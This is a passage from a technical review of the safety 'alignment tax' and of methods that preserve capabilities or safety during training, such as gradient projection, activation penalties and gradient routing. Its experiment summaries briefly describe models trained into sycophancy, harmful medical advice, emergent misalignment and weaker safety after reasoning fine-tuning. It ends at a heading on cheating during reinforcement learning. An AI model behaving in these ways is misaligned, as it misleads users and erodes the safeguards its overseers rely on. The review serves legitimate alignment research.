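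*Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) measures the tax as a difference in benchmark scores, which keeps the sign, so an improvement appears as a negative tax. The geometric version could also keep the sign by reporting cos α for each task instead of its square.

### When two safety goals conflict

Young also applies the geometry to conflicts between two safety goals, such as harmlessness and helpfulness. Young argues that if better reasoning makes a model more helpful but less harmless, holding reasoning fixed would improve the trade-off between the two goals, because it removes one source of conflict between them.

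A numerical example makes this doubtful. Let the two goals be perpendicular, let reasoning overlap with them by 0.5 and −0.5, and let B be 1. Without the constraint, a shift midway between the goals gains 0.707 on each. That shift leaves reasoning unchanged, so the best equal gain with reasoning held fixed is also 0.707. But Young's measure rises from 0.707 to 0.816, because it divides each gain by the most that goal could achieve on its own, and the constraint lowers that maximum from 1 to 0.866. A constraint only removes options, so it can't improve the best available result. Holding reasoning fixed might still help in practice if training would otherwise settle on a worse shift.

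### What happens as models get wider

Some of the overlap between safety and a capability may exist only because the layer is too narrow to keep them apart. Young therefore divides each overlap into an intrinsic value γᵢ, which would remain in an infinitely wide layer, and a packing residual, which comes from the limited number of dimensions. If the capability directions are close to perpendicular to one another, the tax rate is roughly

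τ ≈ τ₀ + m′/d

Here τ₀ is the sum of the squared intrinsic overlaps, and m′ is the number of capabilities with no intrinsic relation to safety. The second term assumes that these capabilities point in random directions. Over any set of d perpendicular directions, the squared overlaps with **v** add up to 1, so a random direction has an expected squared overlap of 1/d. At a width of 4,096, this is about 0.00024, and the overlap itself is typically about 0.016.

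If nothing is intrinsically related to safety, the formula gives these values:

| Unrelated capabilities | Tax rate at width 4,096 | Free gain at width 4,096, B = 1 | Tax rate at width 8,192 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.002 | 0.999 | 0.001 |
| 100 | 0.024 | 0.988 | 0.012 |
| 1,000 | 0.244 | 0.869 | 0.122 |
| 2,048 | 0.500 | 0.707 | 0.250 |

Doubling the width halves the packing part only if the number of capabilities stays the same. With 2,000 unrelated capabilities at a width of 8,192, the tax rate is again 0.244. Young shows that the packing part vanishes as width increases if the number of capabilities grows more slowly than width, but persists if it grows in proportion. This number includes only the capabilities that engineers want to hold fixed, so a wider model that learns many new features does not necessarily have a higher tax rate.

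Widening a layer cannot remove the limit set by intrinsic overlap. If one capability has an intrinsic overlap of 0.5 with safety, τ₀ is 0.25. Adding 100 unrelated capabilities at a width of 4,096 brings the tax rate to about 0.274 and the free gain to 0.852. An infinitely wide layer would raise the free gain only to 0.866.

The intrinsic part corresponds fairly well to reuse, and the packing part to superposition. Young's example of intrinsic overlap is persuasive writing, which may need the same skills as manipulation, such as modelling the reader's beliefs and choosing an emotional framing. Likewise, knowledge that helps a chemist may also help someone make a dangerous compound.

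The match isn't exact, because intrinsic overlap can also come from features that often occur in the same text, even if neither task needs the other's computation. τ₀ is a sum of squares, which removes the sign, so a large value could come from a permanent conflict or a permanent benefit. For instance, a model that understands chemistry better may also be better at recognising a dangerous request.

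### How far the assumptions hold

Safety training shifts the activations differently on every input, but the theory uses a single average shift. This could be misleading if training changes how a model processes harmful prompts but not mathematics problems. The average shift might then point away from the mathematics direction even though the model solves the problems as well as before. Young acknowledges that an average is also of little use for adversarial inputs, where the worst case matters.

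The theory treats each layer separately, but training usually changes many layers at once, and later layers transform the output of earlier ones. A low tax rate at one layer therefore doesn't guarantee a low rate at the next.

Rescaling every capability gradient to length one discards information about how sensitive each capability is. If one task's gradient is ten times as long as another's, the same shift changes its performance ten times as much, even when both gradients are at the same angle to safety. The tax rate alone therefore can't predict how many points a model will lose on a benchmark, although Young presents it as a predictor of how much performance on each task will drop.

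The budget can also change the angles. A KL penalty restricts some directions more than others, and Young handles this by stretching the space until the budget is the same in all directions. Suppose **v** is (1, 0), **c** is (0.5, 0.866), and the penalty for moving along the second axis is four times as high as along the first. After stretching, the tax rate is 0.57 instead of 0.25. Calculating the rate from raw activations could therefore give the wrong answer even if every direction is correct.

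Another assumption is that changes are small enough for only first-order effects to matter. In *Tradeoffs Between Alignment and Helpfulness in Language Models with Steering Methods*, Wolf, Wies and colleagues (2024) studied the effects of steering a model by adding a vector to its activations at each layer. In their theory, alignment at first rises in proportion to the length of the vector, while helpfulness, meaning the probability of a correct answer, falls with the square of the length. They steered models towards or away from harmful and racist answers, measured their performance on knowledge questions and coding, and found the predicted pattern.

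The quadratic loss arises because steering in effect adds random noise to the scores of unrelated answers. Suppose a model chooses between two answers and gives the correct one a probability of 0.9. Noise that is equally likely to raise or lower the difference between their scores by 0.5 reduces the average probability to 0.891. Noise of 1 reduces it to 0.864, about four times the loss. The first-order effects cancel, so a first-order theory would predict no loss at all. The loss is minor for small shifts, and Wolf and colleagues conclude that light steering can be worthwhile. For larger shifts, the "tax-free" gain comes with a loss of capability that the tax rate leaves out.

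Training can also move towards sensitive directions after it starts, as Springer and colleagues showed for weights. Young notes that the safety and capability directions may rotate when the model changes a lot, and limits the theory to models close to the original.

### Is there one safety direction?

The main version of the theory has a single safety direction, based on earlier evidence that one direction controls refusal, though Young allows for a larger subspace. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) reports evidence against a single direction. It compared refused harmful requests with answered harmless ones to get one direction, and refused harmless requests with the same answered requests to get another. The two directions had a cosine similarity of only about 0.10. Refusing a harmful request and mistakenly refusing a harmless one may therefore involve quite different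 directions, each with its own tax rate.

Different directions can also have similar effects. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) compared ways of finding a vector that makes a model's written reasoning more faithful. Some methods took the difference between average activations in two conditions, and others optimised the vector directly. In all three models tested, the two kinds of method produced vectors that were almost perpendicular (absolute cosine at most 0.04) but changed behaviour to a comparable degree.

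This makes the tax rate ambiguous, because one of these vectors could overlap heavily with a capability and the other hardly at all. Young defines capability directions as gradients, which describe how to change performance, but defines the safety direction by how well it measures safety. A direction that measures a property well is not necessarily the best one for changing it. Defining safety by a gradient too would remove the ambiguity for small changes. The ambiguity could also be useful, since engineers could choose whichever effective direction reduces capability least.

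### Testing the theory with model width

Young proposes measuring each task's tax rate across a family of models and plotting it against width. If the rate falls as width increases, the task's overlap with safety comes from packing, and larger models should reduce it. If the rate levels off above zero, the overlap is intrinsic, which Young interprets as a fundamental trade-off. No one appears to have published results from this test.

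This test would be hard to carry out. For one unrelated task, the expected tax rate falls from about 0.001 at a width of 1,024 to 0.0001 at 8,192, and errors in estimating the directions could easily hide such a small change. For a related task, packing has a larger effect, but it can raise or lower the rate. At a width of 4,096, a typical chance overlap of 0.016 would move an intrinsic overlap of 0.5 to 0.516 or 0.484, and the tax rate to 0.27 or 0.23. The curve could therefore approach its final level from above or below, and the error shrinks only with the square root of the width. Researchers would also need to plot the signed cosine to tell whether a curve that levels off shows a lasting conflict or a lasting benefit.

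If random packing is a good approximation, the chance overlap of 0.016 is far too small to explain a large loss on any one task, unless that task is unusually sensitive to small shifts. Large drops in mathematical performance after safety training, like those Huang and colleagues measured, would then have to come from intrinsic overlap, second-order damage, or training that moves the activations in directions safety doesn't require. The success of rewording the training data makes the last explanation plausible.

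However, real networks don't pack features at random. In Liu and colleagues' toy networks, rare features overlapped more than common ones, so a rarely active safety feature could overlap with capabilities more than the formula implies.

*How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) reports an average overlap (cosine) of 0.262 between directions for different moral concepts in OLMo-2 1B and 0.240 in OLMo-2 7B. Random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions would typically overlap by about 0.02. The small drop from the 1B model to the 7B model suggests that most of the overlap is intrinsic. But these are only two models, and the overlaps are among moral concepts, not between safety and capability.

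Benchmark results show a clearer trend with model size. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) summarises earlier experiments in which training on human feedback lowered the scores of models with fewer than about 10 billion parameters but raised those of models with 13 and 52 billion. If chance overlaps shrink as models grow, the loss could fade, but it wouldn't become a consistent gain, because chance overlaps are as likely to help as to harm. The gain could come from a positive intrinsic overlap or from larger models learning better from the feedback. Parameter count also depends on both width and depth, so these results can't replace Young's test.

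In *Lying Is Just a Phase*, Amin (2026) makes the stronger claim that reasoning and truthfulness conflict because narrow models have too little room at the output. Across eight Pythia models, scores on a reasoning test and a truthfulness test had a correlation of −0.989, so models that reasoned better were less truthful. After Amin divided both scores by the model's width, the correlation became +0.963. Four other model families showed the same reversal.

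Dividing by width can produce this reversal by itself, as Amin partly concedes. Suppose a tenfold increase in width raises a reasoning score from 30 to 60 and lowers a truthfulness score from 40 to 35. After dividing by relative width, the scores go from 30 to 6 and from 40 to 3.5, so both fall. A separate test on Pythia-1B avoids this problem. The similarity between the model's representations of reasoning and truthfulness prompts dropped from 0.725 to 0.639 at the output layer, and widening that layer raised it to 0.805. But this similarity doesn't measure whether the model becomes more truthful. The main comparison also used models before any safety training, so it can't show how much capability models lose in that training.

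### Evidence from forgetting

The closest controlled experiments on width come from research on catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses an earlier skill while learning a new one. In *Wide Neural Networks Forget Less Catastrophically* (2021), Mirzadeh, Chaudhry and colleagues trained small networks on five tasks in turn, each using handwritten digits rotated by a different angle. They measured forgetting as the average drop from a network's best accuracy on a task to its accuracy on that task at the end of training.

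Forgetting fell from 36.9 percentage points at a width of 32 to 31.5 at 128, 29.6 at 512 and 26.7 at 2,048. The wider networks learned new tasks at least as well, so they did not preserve old skills just by learning less. The gradients for different tasks also became closer to perpendicular with increasing width, as expected from packing.

The speed of the decline fits the model less well. If forgetting were a fixed amount plus a term proportional to 1/width, each fourfold increase in width would reduce it by a quarter as much as the one before. After the first reduction of 5.4 points, the next two should have been about 1.4 and 0.3, but they were 1.9 and 2.9. Forgetting differs from the tax rate, and these gradients describe weights rather than activations, but the result shows that a benefit from width need not follow the 1/d formula.

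Other networks barely benefit from extra width. *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2020) reports that forgetting hardly depended on width in three common types of image network, even when the number of parameters varied about tenfold. *On the Disconnect Between Theory and Practice of Neural Networks* (2023) finds that wider shallow networks forget less, but suggests that the architectures people use in practice are not wide enough to benefit much. It recommends changing the training updates instead, so that learning a new task disturbs the old ones as little as possible.

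## Training updates that avoid the directions capabilities depend on

Engineers can try to reduce the alignment tax by changing each training update before applying it. One method, gradient projection, estimates which weight directions matter for a capability, removes the part of the safety update along those directions, and applies the rest.

### Removing part of an update

Suppose a model has two weights and safety training produces the update (3, 4). If mathematical ability depends on the direction (1, 0), projection removes that component and leaves (0, 4). The update's length falls from 5 to 4, which is 80 percent of the original. If (3, 4) is the direction that improves safety fastest, the shortened update gives 16/25, or 64 percent, of the original safety improvement.

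To protect several directions at once, let the columns of U be perpendicular vectors of length one that span them. If **g** is the safety gradient, the projected gradient is

**g** − U(Uᵀ**g**)

The protected directions are usually gradients too. A small weight change Δ**θ** changes the loss on a capability by about **c** · Δ**θ**, where **c** is the gradient of that loss, so a change at right angles to **c** doesn't affect the loss to first order. The 80 percent in the example is Young's tax-free gain, √(1 − τ), with a tax rate τ of 0.36, applied to weights instead of activations.

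Projection removes the overlap even when the overlap would help. If the first component of the update (3, 4) would have improved the model's mathematics, projecting the update to (0, 4) loses that improvement. Sun and colleagues' SAVeR² adjusts safety updates when they conflict with reasoning training, so it can keep the ones that help.

### Protecting capability gradients

*Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* introduces a method of this kind, Orthogonal Gradient Projection for Safety Alignment (OGPSA). The researchers used 200 examples of helpful answers and 200 of truthful ones as reference data. The algorithm computes one gradient for each set, converts these into two perpendicular directions, and removes both from every safety update. It recalculates the directions every 30 steps when training on example answers, and every 5 steps in direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains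 a model to prefer the better of two answers.

The team trained two models on 10,000 safety examples, first with example answers and then with DPO. The table shows the team's average result on four safety tests and its average on six other tests of knowledge, science, following instructions, helpfulness and resistance to altered text.

| Model | Safety training | Safety (%) | General ability (%) |
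|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | None | 55.8 | 56.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Ordinary | 88.4 | 51.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | With projection | 87.8 | 55.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 62.7 | 49.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Ordinary | 79.7 | 43.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | With projection | 80.0 | 47.9 |

Projection recovered nearly two thirds of the lost general ability in Qwen and over three quarters in Llama, with almost no change in average safety. Mixing 10,000 general examples into the training data, or averaging the trained weights with the original ones, preserved about as much general ability but left the models 7 to 14 points less safe.

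The paper's headline figure overstates how broad the benefit was. For Qwen, the "average gain" over the original model, which is the mean of the percentage changes on ten tests, rises from 34.0 to 42.7 percent with projection. About 86 percent of that rise comes from SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions on which projection raised accuracy from 0.5 to 3.0 percent. On MMLU, a broad knowledge test, the model scored slightly lower when trained with projection (70.6 percent) than without it (72.1 percent).

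Projection improved Qwen's accuracy on the GSM8K mathematics benchmark by 0.5 to 1.2 points compared with ordinary safety training. The researchers give no mathematics scores for the original model, so we can't tell whether safety training with projection still reduced accuracy. They did not test coding.

### Protecting the output of each layer

Niu, Xiao and colleagues (2025) protect what each layer computes on ordinary prompts in *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization*. A weight matrix W turns an incoming activation vector **k** into W**k**, so an update ΔW that satisfies ΔW**k** = 0 leaves the output for **k** unchanged.

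For example, let W be the single row (2, 1), and let all general prompts produce activations along (1, 0). The output for (1, 0) is 2. Adding any nonzero multiple of (0, 1) to W leaves that output at 2 but changes the output for a harmful prompt whose activations are (0.6, 0.8). If harmful prompts also produced activations only along (1, 0), no update that preserved the outputs for general prompts could change the outputs for harmful ones.

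NSPO records the activations entering each layer on 1,000 examples of common sense, mathematics and code. It then restricts every update to the directions in which these activations are almost zero. If they were exactly zero in those directions, even a large update would leave each layer's output, and therefore the model's output, unchanged on the recorded examples. OGPSA guarantees only that small updates do little damage. In practice, NSPO's guarantee is also approximate, because real activations extend at least slightly in nearly every direction and the researchers have to choose a cutoff for what counts as zero.

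NSPO applies this restriction to reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to each prompt, a separate safety classifier scores them, and training makes the answers that score above the group's average more likely. The table shows some of the results. The HarmBench and SORRY-Bench figures are the percentages of harmful requests that succeeded. GSM8K, MATH and OlympiadBench test mathematics, LiveCodeBench tests coding, and AlpacaEval tests how well a model follows instructions.

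| Test | Llama 3 8B, before | Llama 3 8B, after | Qwen2.5 7B, before | Qwen2.5 7B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench (lower is safer) | 7.5 | 0.2 | 13.8 | 0.5 |
| SORRY-Bench (lower is safer) | 34.2 | 16.8 | 41.9 | 19.5 |
| GSM8K | 75.4 | 76.4 | 81.7 | 82.0 |
| MATH | 27.6 | 27.1 | 74.8 | 75.1 |
| OlympiadBench | 5.7 | 5.0 | 37.8 | 39.0 |
| LiveCodeBench | 13.4 | 13.4 | 24.1 | 24.1 |
| AlpacaEval | 96.2 | 93.2 | 94.4 | 94.3 |

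According to the abstract, the method does not sacrifice accuracy on mathematics, code or instruction following, but the results section lists losses of up to 2.67 percent. The scores are closer to what the results section describes. Coding scores didn't change in either model. Mathematics scores improved slightly in Qwen, while Llama gained a point on GSM8K and lost less than a point on each of the two harder tests. The largest loss was Llama's 2.9-point drop in instruction following.

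W-DOOR, a variant of preference training, made Qwen about as safe on HarmBench as NSPO did but cut its MATH score from 74.8 to 37.2 percent. BFPO, which trains on a mixture of safety and general data, preserved Qwen's capabilities about as well as NSPO, but 11.3 percent of HarmBench requests still succeeded. These methods differ from NSPO in much more than projection, so Niu and colleagues also ran NSPO's reinforcement learning without projection. With no constraint, the model became safe but lost considerable general ability. Replacing projection with a KL penalty preserved the model's abilities but left it much less safe.

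The trade-off remained, however. When the researchers increased the number of general examples from 500 to 2,000, the model kept more of its general ability but became less safe, because fewer directions were left for safety training. Neither the NSPO nor the OGPSA tests directly measure how often a model refuses harmless requests, the side effect that SAVeR² produced while preserving reasoning.

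### Protecting safety during other training

Engineers can also reverse the procedure and remove safety-relevant directions from the updates that teach a new skill. *Selective Generalization*, by Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues, compared this with six other ways of keeping unwanted behaviour from spreading during fine-tuning. It limited each method to a set of examples of good behaviour less than a quarter the size of the training data.

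In one experiment, researchers trained Qwen3 8B to give harmful medical advice and used about 300 examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers to try to keep it well behaved on other subjects. They compared several methods, varying the strength of each, and plotted how well the model learned the medical task against how aligned it remained elsewhere. Better alignment generally came with worse performance on the task. Mixing the good examples into the training data did not help, and giving them more weight improved alignment but weakened learning. A KL penalty on the good examples and DPO gave the best trade-offs, ahead of gradient projection.

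The other experiment trained a small model, Gemma 2B, to find greatest common divisors. In some examples the user proposed a correct answer and asked for confirmation. The model improved at mathematics but also became sycophantic, confirming wrong answers even when it could give the right ones. In the protective examples, an assistant corrected mistakes about capital cities. Here gradient projection gave the best combination of mathematical ability and resistance to sycophancy, but results varied widely across six training runs.

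Azarbal and colleagues do not explain why the ranking changed. It may have changed because harmful medical advice and general misalignment rely on the same persona, as the evidence on emergent misalignment suggests. Projection would then block much of what the model needs to learn the task. A KL penalty can also correct earlier damage, because it grows as the model's outputs move away from the original ones, whereas projection only limits the next step.

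A penalty on activations has the same advantage. Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty*, studied models that became less safe after fine-tuning on 10,000 reasoning examples with no harmful content. For each layer, they took the average difference between the model's activations when it refused a harmful request and when it complied. If **s** is this direction, scaled to length one, fine-tuning moves the activations along it by

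d = (**h**_new − **h**_old) · **s**

The method adds half the average of d² over selected layers to the training loss. Fine-tuning without this penalty raised the proportion of harmful answers from 10.0 to 20.3 percent in Qwen2.5 3B and from 13.3 to 25.3 percent in the 7B model. With the penalty, the proportions after fine-tuning were 10.0 and 11.3 percent.

The effect on reasoning is less clear. With the penalty, accuracy on the science test GPQA was 2.7 points lower in the 3B model and 4.4 points lower in the 7B model than after ordinary fine-tuning. The 3B model scored only 25.9 percent, about what guessing would achieve. Changes in competition mathematics were mixed, and ordinary fine-tuning had barely improved reasoning, so the experiment can't show whether the penalty would preserve a large gain. Fine-tuning on the same data also did not produce the original problem, weaker safety with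 intact reasoning, in Qwen2.5 14B, Gemma 3 4B or Ministral 3 3B.

Protecting part of a network can also shift the damage elsewhere. When Zhu and colleagues penalised layers 20 to 26 of the 3B model, activations in those layers stopped moving along the safety direction, but activations in later layers moved as much as before and safety did not recover. The penalty worked only after they extended it to layers 19 to 32.

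### Choosing different coordinates for the weights

In *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization*, Kim, Won and colleagues (2026) argue that freezing individual weights protects safety poorly because safe behaviour depends on information spread across many weights, so training the remaining ones can still overwrite it. Suppose safety depends on the sum of two weights, and a new task calls for the update (4, 2), which would change the sum by 6. Freezing the first weight gives (0, 2), which still changes the sum by 2. If we instead describe the weights by their sum and their difference, we can freeze the sum and train only the difference. The update becomes (1, −1), which leaves safety unchanged.

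Kim and colleagues' method, WSR-Tune, derives new coordinates from the activations that harmful prompts and refusals produce. It rewrites each weight matrix in these coordinates, measures how strongly the loss on safety examples responds to each number in the new matrix, and freezes the most sensitive ones during fine-tuning. In a safety-tuned version of Llama 2 7B, ordinary fine-tuning gave an average score of 53.8 across four kinds of attack, where lower is safer. Freezing 10 percent of the original weights reduced this to 34.0, and freezing half of them reduced it to 18.4. Freezing 10 percent in the new coordinates gave 14.7. These figures don't measure how well each version learned the new task, but Kim and colleagues report that WSR-Tune balances safety and task performance better overall than methods that use the original coordinates.

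Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Safety Alignment via SAE-Constructed Low-Rank Subspace Adaptation*, use sparse autoencoder features to choose the starting directions for safety training. They argue that superposition hides these directions in ordinary activations, and prove that a standard method recovers only one of them. But the standard method returns a single direction by design, so the proof doesn't show that ordinary activations lack the information. With their method, Gemma 2 9B responded safely up to 99.6 percent of the time, 7.4 percentage points more than with ordinary fine-tuning of all the weights.

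### Why projection works without a separate safety subspace

Projection requires only that part of the safety gradient lie outside the protected directions. It doesn't require a subspace of weights devoted to safety, so these results don't contradict those of Ponkshe and colleagues, who found no such subspace. OGPSA protects two directions in a space with billions of dimensions. Even if the safety gradient had a cosine of 0.3 with each, the projected update would keep √(1 − 0.18), or 91 percent, of its length.

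The two kinds of study also measure different directions. Ponkshe and colleagues ranked directions by how much the weights had changed over training, whereas a capability gradient shows which changes to the current weights would affect performance. If training changes one weight by 10 and another by 1, the update is mostly along the first. But if performance on mathematics depends only on the second, the gradient of the mathematics loss lies along the second.

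Safe LoRA, one of the methods Azarbal and colleagues compared, projects updates onto directions taken from the difference between a model's aligned and original weights. It performed poorly in both experiments, which is consistent with Ponkshe and colleagues' finding that directions of this kind are not specific to safety.

Gradients may show more structure. *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports that safety gradients occupy a few directions, while mathematics and coding gradients spread over many more. Even small overlaps can matter. Zhu and colleagues found an average cosine of only about −0.13 between reasoning and safety directions in activation space, yet harmful answers roughly doubled in both models. Removing a small component can therefore prevent a lot of damage if behaviour is very sensitive to it.

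How much projection weakens a safety update depends on why the directions overlap. If two unrelated functions overlap only because the network has packed them together, the overlapping part of the update should usually be small, and removing it should have little effect. If safety and a capability need opposite changes to the same computation, projection may remove the component that would have made the model safer.

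### Drift and missing capabilities

A gradient describes how the loss changes only near the model's current weights. Suppose the loss on a capability is x + 2y², where x and y are two weights that start at zero. The gradient is (1, 0), so projection permits any change in y. Changing y by 0.04 raises the loss by 0.0032, but changing it by 0.4 raises the loss by 0.32, a hundred times as much. At y = 0.4 the gradient is (1, 1.6), so the direction that needs protection has turned by 58 degrees.

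In OGPSA's experiments, Qwen scored 1.5 percent on SimpleQA after DPO when the protected directions were calculated once and never updated, about the same as without projection (1.6 percent). Recalculating them every five steps raised the score to 3.4 percent. Recalculating them every two steps instead made the model safer but worse at following instructions.

Projecting updates to protect safety has the same problem, because curvature can bend updates into sensitive directions, as Springer and colleagues showed. *When Safety Routing Breaks* also reports that harmless fine-tuning made safety more sensitive to weight changes in late MLP blocks, so an estimate made before training could miss the directions that later need the most protection.

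Frequent updates can't protect an ability missing from the reference data. With only helpfulness examples as reference data, OGPSA raised Qwen's SimpleQA score after DPO from 1.6 to just 1.9 percent. With only truthfulness examples, the score reached 3.2 percent, but the model became worse at following instructions. Azarbal and colleagues saw the same limitation in their sycophancy experiment, where the model kept confirming wrong answers about greatest common divisors unless the examples covered that topic.

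Some protection carries over between subjects. When 200 school mathematics problems replaced all of OGPSA's reference data, Qwen scored 3.4 percent on SimpleQA after training on example answers, compared with 0.8 percent without projection, and it also followed instructions better. The gradients for different abilities may share a component, perhaps one that reflects a general tendency to answer questions instead of refusing them. If so, projection partly preserves the model's tendency to answer, which would look like preserved knowledge on a test that counts refusals as errors.

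## Separating functions into modules

Gradient projection leaves a network's functions mixed together and adjusts each update to avoid disrupting the ones worth protecting. Another approach gives each function its own part of the network, or module, so that engineers can change or remove one without affecting the rest.

A network is structurally modular if its parts have many connections inside them and few between them. It is functionally modular if each part does a distinct job.

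### Few connections do not guarantee separate jobs

*Clusterability in Neural Networks* (2021) reports that trained networks often divide into densely connected clusters more cleanly than randomly initialised ones. This finding describes only the networks' wiring. In *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, Béna and Goodman (2021) tested whether such wiring makes the parts specialise. Their network had two parts of 100 neurons each, and each part received an image of a different handwritten digit. The network had to report one digit if both were odd or both were even, and the other digit otherwise. Each part could therefore recognise its own digit and send the other part a single bit indicating whether that digit was odd or even.

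If p is the fraction of possible connections between the parts that exist, the standard measure of structural modularity for this network is

Q = (1 − p) / (2(1 + p))

Modularity, Q, is 0 when every neuron connects to every other and 0.5 when the two parts are completely separate. With one in ten of the possible connections between the parts, Q is 0.41, which already counts as very modular. But on two of three measures, the parts began to specialise only when Q passed 0.49, with fewer than 1 percent of those connections. The third measure rose earlier, at a Q of about 0.4. Even 1 percent is 100 connections in each direction, which can carry far more than one bit, so each part could still learn a lot about the other's digit.

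In a follow-up with smaller modules, *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, Béna and Goodman (2025) found that modules specialised less when the two digits were often the same. When both modules received both digits, they specialised only if each was too small to recognise both digits by itself. A shortage of neurons, which makes a layer pack its features together, can thus also lead a network to separate functions into different modules.

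*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe et al., 2026) describes an earlier attempt to train networks directly for structural modularity. The attempt produced smaller circuits but did not increase specialisation by task.

### Separate functions without separate neurons

The reverse can also happen. Suppose one task depends on the sum of two neurons' activations and another on their difference. Deleting either neuron damages both tasks, but removing the component along (1, 1) disables only the task that depends on the sum.

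Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, tested whether functions are separable using double dissociation, a method from neuroscience. Two functions are separable if damage to one part of a network impairs only the first and damage to another part impairs only the second. They trained small recurrent networks on 11 cognitive tasks and compared two tasks that need different computations. In one type of network, removing the neurons that seemed specialised for one task also impaired the other, giving a dissociation score of 0.00. They then trained a change of coordinates to separate the tasks and removed subspaces instead of neurons, which raised the score to 0.37 with a rotation and 0.47 with a more general linear map.

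In language models, they found a similar separation between grammar and meaning, but they tested it by checking which sentences each subspace grouped together, which is weaker evidence than removing a subspace. Still, the result suggests that Ponkshe and colleagues could have missed a safety subspace, since they examined the dominant directions of weight updates and did not train a search for separable subspaces.

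### Choosing where a network learns

Engineers can decide before training where in a network a function should go, instead of searching for modules afterwards. In *Gradient Routing*, Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) label some of the training data, such as text about viruses, and choose a region of the network for it. During training, every example passes through the whole network, but the labelled examples update only the chosen region. After training, the researchers remove the region or adjust its strength.

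The middle step needs only a small change to the training code. If a is an activation and m is its mask, which is 0 or 1, the layer passes on

m × a + (1 − m) × stop(a)

where "stop" keeps the value of a but blocks its gradient. The sum always equals a, so the mask affects what the network learns from the example without affecting its output.

Cloud and colleagues first tried this on a network that compresses images of digits into a code of 32 numbers and then reconstructs them. They routed the digits 0 to 4 to one half of the code and 5 to 9 to the other, with a penalty on large values. A new decoder trained only on the second half of the code could reproduce 5 to 9, but its output was almost the same for every image of 0 to 4.

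They then trained a language model with 28 million parameters on children's stories and tried to remove its ability to predict stories that mention forests or trees. When they had labels for all these stories, leaving them out of training made the removal hardest to reverse. When they labelled only some, routing worked better than leaving out the labelled ones. However, the model also became worse at predicting other stories, and this decline grew with the amount of data they routed.

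The drawback was clearer in a model with 0.7 billion parameters. The researchers routed just 20 words related to virology, such as "virus" and "vaccine", to 80 neurons in each of eight layers. After deleting those neurons, they repaired the model with 32 training steps on general text, then tried to restore its knowledge of virology by retraining it on two examples. The table shows how much the prediction loss rose above its original level.

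| Test text | After deletion | After repair and retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Virology | +1.69 | +0.18 |
| Virology, not counting the 20 words | +1.64 | +0.17 |
| General web text | +1.94 | +0.03 |

Deletion alone hurt the model's performance on general text more than on virology. The damage became selective only after the repair, so the region must have held much that the model needed for ordinary text but could quickly relearn elsewhere.

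Routing can also separate behaviours in reinforcement learning. Cloud and colleagues trained an agent to reach a diamond and avoid a ghost on a five-by-five grid. Only some episodes had a label recording which one the agent reached, and the agent could see whether an episode would be labelled. With ordinary rewards, the agent learned to avoid ghosts in labelled episodes and to approach nearby ones in unlabelled episodes. With routing, labelled episodes updated either a "diamond" module or a "ghost" module, and the researchers then used only the diamond module. With 5 percent of episodes labelled, this agent did about as well as agents trained by other methods with six times as many labels.

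### Why a few labels can be enough

Routing 20 words affected virology text in general, and labels for a few episodes shaped behaviour in the rest. Cloud and colleagues call this effect absorption. Once the chosen region has learned something useful from the labelled data, it also helps with similar unlabelled data. This reduces the remaining error, so the rest of the network gets less training signal to learn the same thing.

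For example, suppose the network's output is a + b, where a comes from the chosen region and b from the rest, and the correct output is 1. Both start at zero, and half the relevant examples have labels. Labelled examples raise only a, while unlabelled ones raise a and b equally, so a grows twice as fast as b. Training stops when a is 2/3 and b is 1/3, so deleting the region leaves a third of the ability. If the labelled examples had been discarded instead, the network could have learned the full ability from the unlabelled ones.

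Absorption therefore requires the region's features to help with the unlabelled examples too. This may explain why absorption failed in DEMix, an earlier design that gives each category of data its own module and runs only that module on it. A module can't reduce the error on unlabelled examples if it never runs on them.

### Removing knowledge from language models

*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) improved the method by masking weight gradients instead of activation gradients, so less information from the labelled data reaches the rest of the network. This version, called selective gradient masking, also switches off the chosen region for some of the other data, so the rest of the model learns to work without it.

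To test how much still leaks through, they trained a model with 64 million parameters on English and Spanish stories, aiming to remove Spanish. In one run, a fifth of the Spanish text (144 million tokens) was unlabelled. After deletion, the model knew about as much Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from 965,000 tokens, less than 1 percent of the unlabelled amount. Larger models leaked less, but they tested only models with 8 to 64 million parameters.

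A harder test used a model with 254 million parameters trained on Wikipedia. The researchers routed biology articles to one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 MLP neurons in each layer. They compared this masking method with two ways of filtering the training data. Weak filtering removed the biology articles, and strict filtering also removed those on medicine, chemistry and environmental science. At any given level of general performance, masking removed more biology knowledge than either filter. It also left the model better at the related subjects than strict filtering did.

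The removal was hard to undo. With further training on biology, the masked and strictly filtered models each needed 350 steps to regain the knowledge of an ordinary model, and the weakly filtered model needed 325. A model treated with RMU, a method that removes knowledge after training, needed only 50. The masked model may have relearned slowly partly because it was slightly worse overall. When Shilov and colleagues compared it with a weakly filtered model of equal general performance, the two relearned at similar rates in the later stages. Masking made training on general text 5 to 6 percent less efficient.

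Roland and colleagues extended the approach to models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters. They added a small module to a shared core for each of four restricted subjects (virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp). Data on a subject always update its module but only sometimes update the core. After one training run, any combination of modules can be active, whereas filtering requires a separate model for each combination.

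They measured the ability left after removing a module as the share of an ordinary model's training that would give the same loss on that subject. With complete labels, their method closely matched filtering at all model sizes. When half the data had no labels, the remaining ability was equivalent to 60 percent of ordinary training, compared with 85 percent for filtering. The experiments measured prediction loss, not performance on tasks, and included only one run at each of the two largest sizes. They also stopped before safety training, which could blur the separation.

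### Containing cheating during reinforcement learning

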